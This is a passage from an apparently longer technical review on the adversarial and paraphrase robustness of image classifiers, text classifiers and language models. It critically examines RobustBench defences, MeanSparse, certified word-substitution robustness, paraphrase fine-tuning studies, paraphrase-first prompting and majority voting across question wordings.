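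RobustBench generally accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no search of their own while classifying, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Even so, its CIFAR-10 ranking includes four defences that were published in 2019 or 2020, after the warning by Athalye and colleagues, and are less than 1.5% accurate under attack.

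A more recent case is less dramatic. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to networks that have already had adversarial training. Whenever an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the addition replaces it with that average, which blocks small variations. This also flattens the gradient. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the leading CIFAR-10 model is the score of such a network under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A tailored attack, which works around the flattened steps, gives lower figures:

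| Dataset and base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears, and the network ends up slightly worse than without the addition. A score under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack can lower it.

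### Text classifiers and certificates

Adversarial training requires small changes to the input, but words can't be changed by small amounts. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow changed the word vectors instead. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector, moved the vector slightly in the direction that raised the loss, and trained the classifier on the result.

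Training with small changes to word vectors made classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, but the altered vectors don't correspond to real words, and the researchers did not present the method as a defence. Suppose "film" has the vector (0.8, 0.3) and "movie" has (0.7, 0.5). They are about 0.22 apart, so changes of at most 0.05 to "film" would not reach "movie". Larger changes would, but they might also reach words with other meanings. Fu and Barez (2025) later applied a similar idea to large language models in *Same Question, Different Words*, using changes to a model's internal numbers as stand-ins for paraphrases.

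In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues fixed a list of allowed substitutes for each word. They then trained classifiers for which a computer can prove that no combination of those substitutes changes the label.

A toy classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers and labels a review negative if the total is below zero. In the review "a dull film", the word "a" has the value zero.

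| Word | Allowed versions and their numbers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | dull −2.0, boring −1.8, tedious −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| film | film 0.1, movie 0.3, picture 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The total must lie between −1.9 and −1.1, so we know the classifier labels all nine versions of the review negative without running it on each one. This saves much more computation for a long review, which can have millions of versions.

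In a neural network, the same calculation starts with a range for each number in a word's vector and works out the resulting range at every layer. This method, called interval bound propagation, treats the numbers as if they could vary independently, so the ranges include combinations that no actual words produce, and they tend to widen from layer to layer. If the final range stays on one side of the boundary, the label is guaranteed not to change, but if the range crosses the boundary, there may or may not be a real failure. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

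Classifiers trained against worst-case word substitutions were 75% accurate on film reviews under an attack that searched for harmful substitutions, compared with 8% for classifiers trained normally. Adding examples with random substitutions to the training data raised accuracy under attack to only 35%. Text classifiers' weakness to synonyms can therefore be reduced, and training against the worst case does this better than training on random substitutions.

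The certificate covers only the listed words, in their original positions. "I nearly fell asleep watching it" means much the same as "a dull film", but the certificate doesn't cover it because its length and structure are different. Extending the proof to free paraphrase would require a complete description of every sentence with the same meaning, which nobody has. The proof also doesn't establish whether the listed substitutes preserve meaning. If the list included "engineered" as a substitute for "contrived", as in TextFooler's attack, training would push the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning.

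### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

Researchers have no way to list all paraphrases, so they have trained language models on samples of them. Gan and Ng retrained older reading-comprehension models and got modest gains, which were clearest when the extra training data resembled the test data. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) did something similar with chatbots, using multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks.

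He first selected questions on which one particular model was inconsistent:

1. He removed questions that came with a passage, had fewer than ten words or more than three sentences, or didn't end in a question mark. That left 31,610.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question, without changing the answer options.
3. Llama-3.1-8B answered all three wordings with the options in eight different orders, 24 answers in all.
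4. A wording passed if all eight answers were right. Choi kept the question if one or two of its three wordings passed, and discarded it if all or none did.

This left 3,134 general knowledge questions and 7,140 mathematics questions. The test is very sensitive, since a single wrong answer out of 24 is enough for a question to qualify. That wrong answer might also be due more to the order of the options than to the wording.

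Choi's measure of consistency, XParaCon, starts with the accuracy on each wording over the eight orders. It takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question, averages these over all questions and converts the average to a logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point means the average spread has halved. As with other measures of consistency, a model can score highly while being wrong every time.

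Choi then trained three small models on 70% of the questions and tested them on another 15%. In the training instructions, Choi asked the model to restate the question in its own words, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer with a short explanation. In the table, "spread" is the average standard deviation in percentage points, converted back from XParaCon.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
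|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

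Llama had the largest gains in consistency, but it was also the model Choi had used to select the questions. He had picked questions that Llama happened to answer inconsistently, so almost any change to the model or its prompt would probably have made it look more consistent on them. This selection affects Mistral and Qwen3 less, and their gains were much smaller.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of prompting. Choi tested the trained models with the new instructions but the untrained models with a standard prompt. On general knowledge questions, the untrained models had to answer first and then explain, while the trained models had to write a paraphrase before answering. Writing something first may help even without training, so the untrained models should have had the same instructions.

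Choi concludes that training can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones. But after training, Llama-3.1-8B had a spread of 16.2 points on general knowledge, compared with 10.7 for the untrained 70B version. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B beat the 30B model in its family, but it was already ahead before training. The experiment also can't show whether the gains extend to new kinds of rewording, because the same two models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing.

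### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

The fine-tuning study in *Hallucination-R1* did test new kinds of rewording. The researchers had trained a paraphraser to make models fail, and they used it to reword questions from the SimpleQuestions training set. They kept the paraphrases that passed the equivalence check, paired each with the correct answer, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these pairs. Then they tested the model on eight paraphrases per question from each of four paraphrasers. Three of the four had written none of the training paraphrases, although one of those three, DeepSeek-V3, had judged equivalence during the paraphraser's training. The table gives the SimpleQuestions results before and after fine-tuning.

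| Paraphraser used in the test | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

Strict accuracy rose at least as much on paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B as on those from the paraphraser used in training, so the model had not just adapted to one paraphraser's style. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, strict accuracy rose by 3.3 to 4.5 points and average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7.

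Any-wording accuracy fell in every test, by 2.9 to 6.1 points on SimpleQuestions and 1.3 to 2.1 points on PopQA. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that the model more reliably uses the knowledge it already has.

Another explanation is that the model learned to fall back on common answers. SimpleQuestions has many questions of a few types, such as the genre of an album or the profession of a person. If the model gives the most common genre whenever it is unsure, it will be right in every wording for some questions and wrong in every wording for the rest. Strict accuracy then rises and any-wording accuracy falls, even though the model understands paraphrases no better. The program that always gave the most common answer in Elazar and colleagues' study was perfectly consistent for this reason. PopQA asks about similar types of fact, so the model could fall back on common answers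 there too.

The researchers report no comparison with a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions in their original wording. That copy would also learn the common answers and the expected answer format. If its strict accuracy rose as much, the paraphrases would have contributed little. The published results also don't include accuracy on the original wordings or on unrelated tasks, where fine-tuning sometimes lowers performance.

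### Asking the model to paraphrase first

A user can't retrain a commercial chatbot but can change the prompt. Faghih and colleagues prompted models to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to work out what the user wanted, and then give one final answer. The idea was that writing several versions might help if one of them brings out the right answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. The table also gives the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

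| Model | Right, usual prompt | Right, paraphrasing first | Wrong, usual prompt | Wrong, paraphrasing first | Right among attempted, usual prompt | Right among attempted, paraphrasing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% | 19% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% | 9% | 10% |
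| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% | 5% | 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues present as an improvement. But for most of them, wrong answers increased far more, because the models declined to answer much less often. GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional right one, and Qwen3 8B gave more than twenty. The models declined less often even though the prompt included an instruction to say so if they didn't know the answer.

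Only GPT-4.1 gave noticeably more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer right answers, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones, so a larger share of its answers were right. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the method helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-3.5, which is the opposite of what one would conclude from counting only right answers.

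The results are therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing brings out hidden knowledge. A model that guesses more often will get more questions right by luck or from partly learned facts. Telling the models to answer every question, without any paraphrasing, would show how many right answers guessing alone adds.

### Voting across wordings

A system can also ask a model the same question separately in several wordings and choose the most common answer. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right on a single wording. If the model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if the chance is only 30%, that figure falls to about 10%.

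Faghih and colleagues calculated majority answers for 13 models on four benchmarks. The majority answer was less accurate than the single answer to the original wording in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and more accurate in only 8. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 75.1% by majority and 76.3% with the original wording, so voting lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

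The vote looks better when compared with an average reworded question, which may be closer to what a user would type. For every model on GSM8K, the vote was 2.0 to 5.1 points more accurate than the average over wordings. But part of that gain probably comes from outvoting faulty paraphrases, and a user who asks the intended question wouldn't get that part.

Faulty paraphrases may also explain why voting so often did worse than the original wording. When the vote used only GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, the majority answer beat the original wording for 7 of the 13 models, up from 2 in the same analysis without GPT-5's check. Most of the differences were still within about two points either way, which is little improvement for running the model eight or nine times.

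For the factual benchmarks, the researchers graded each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, then took the vote on the grades. A real system has no grades and must count the answers themselves, which could work better. If a model correctly answers "Prague" to four wordings of a question and gives a different wrong city for each of five others, the graded vote is five to four for "wrong", but "Prague" is the most common answer.
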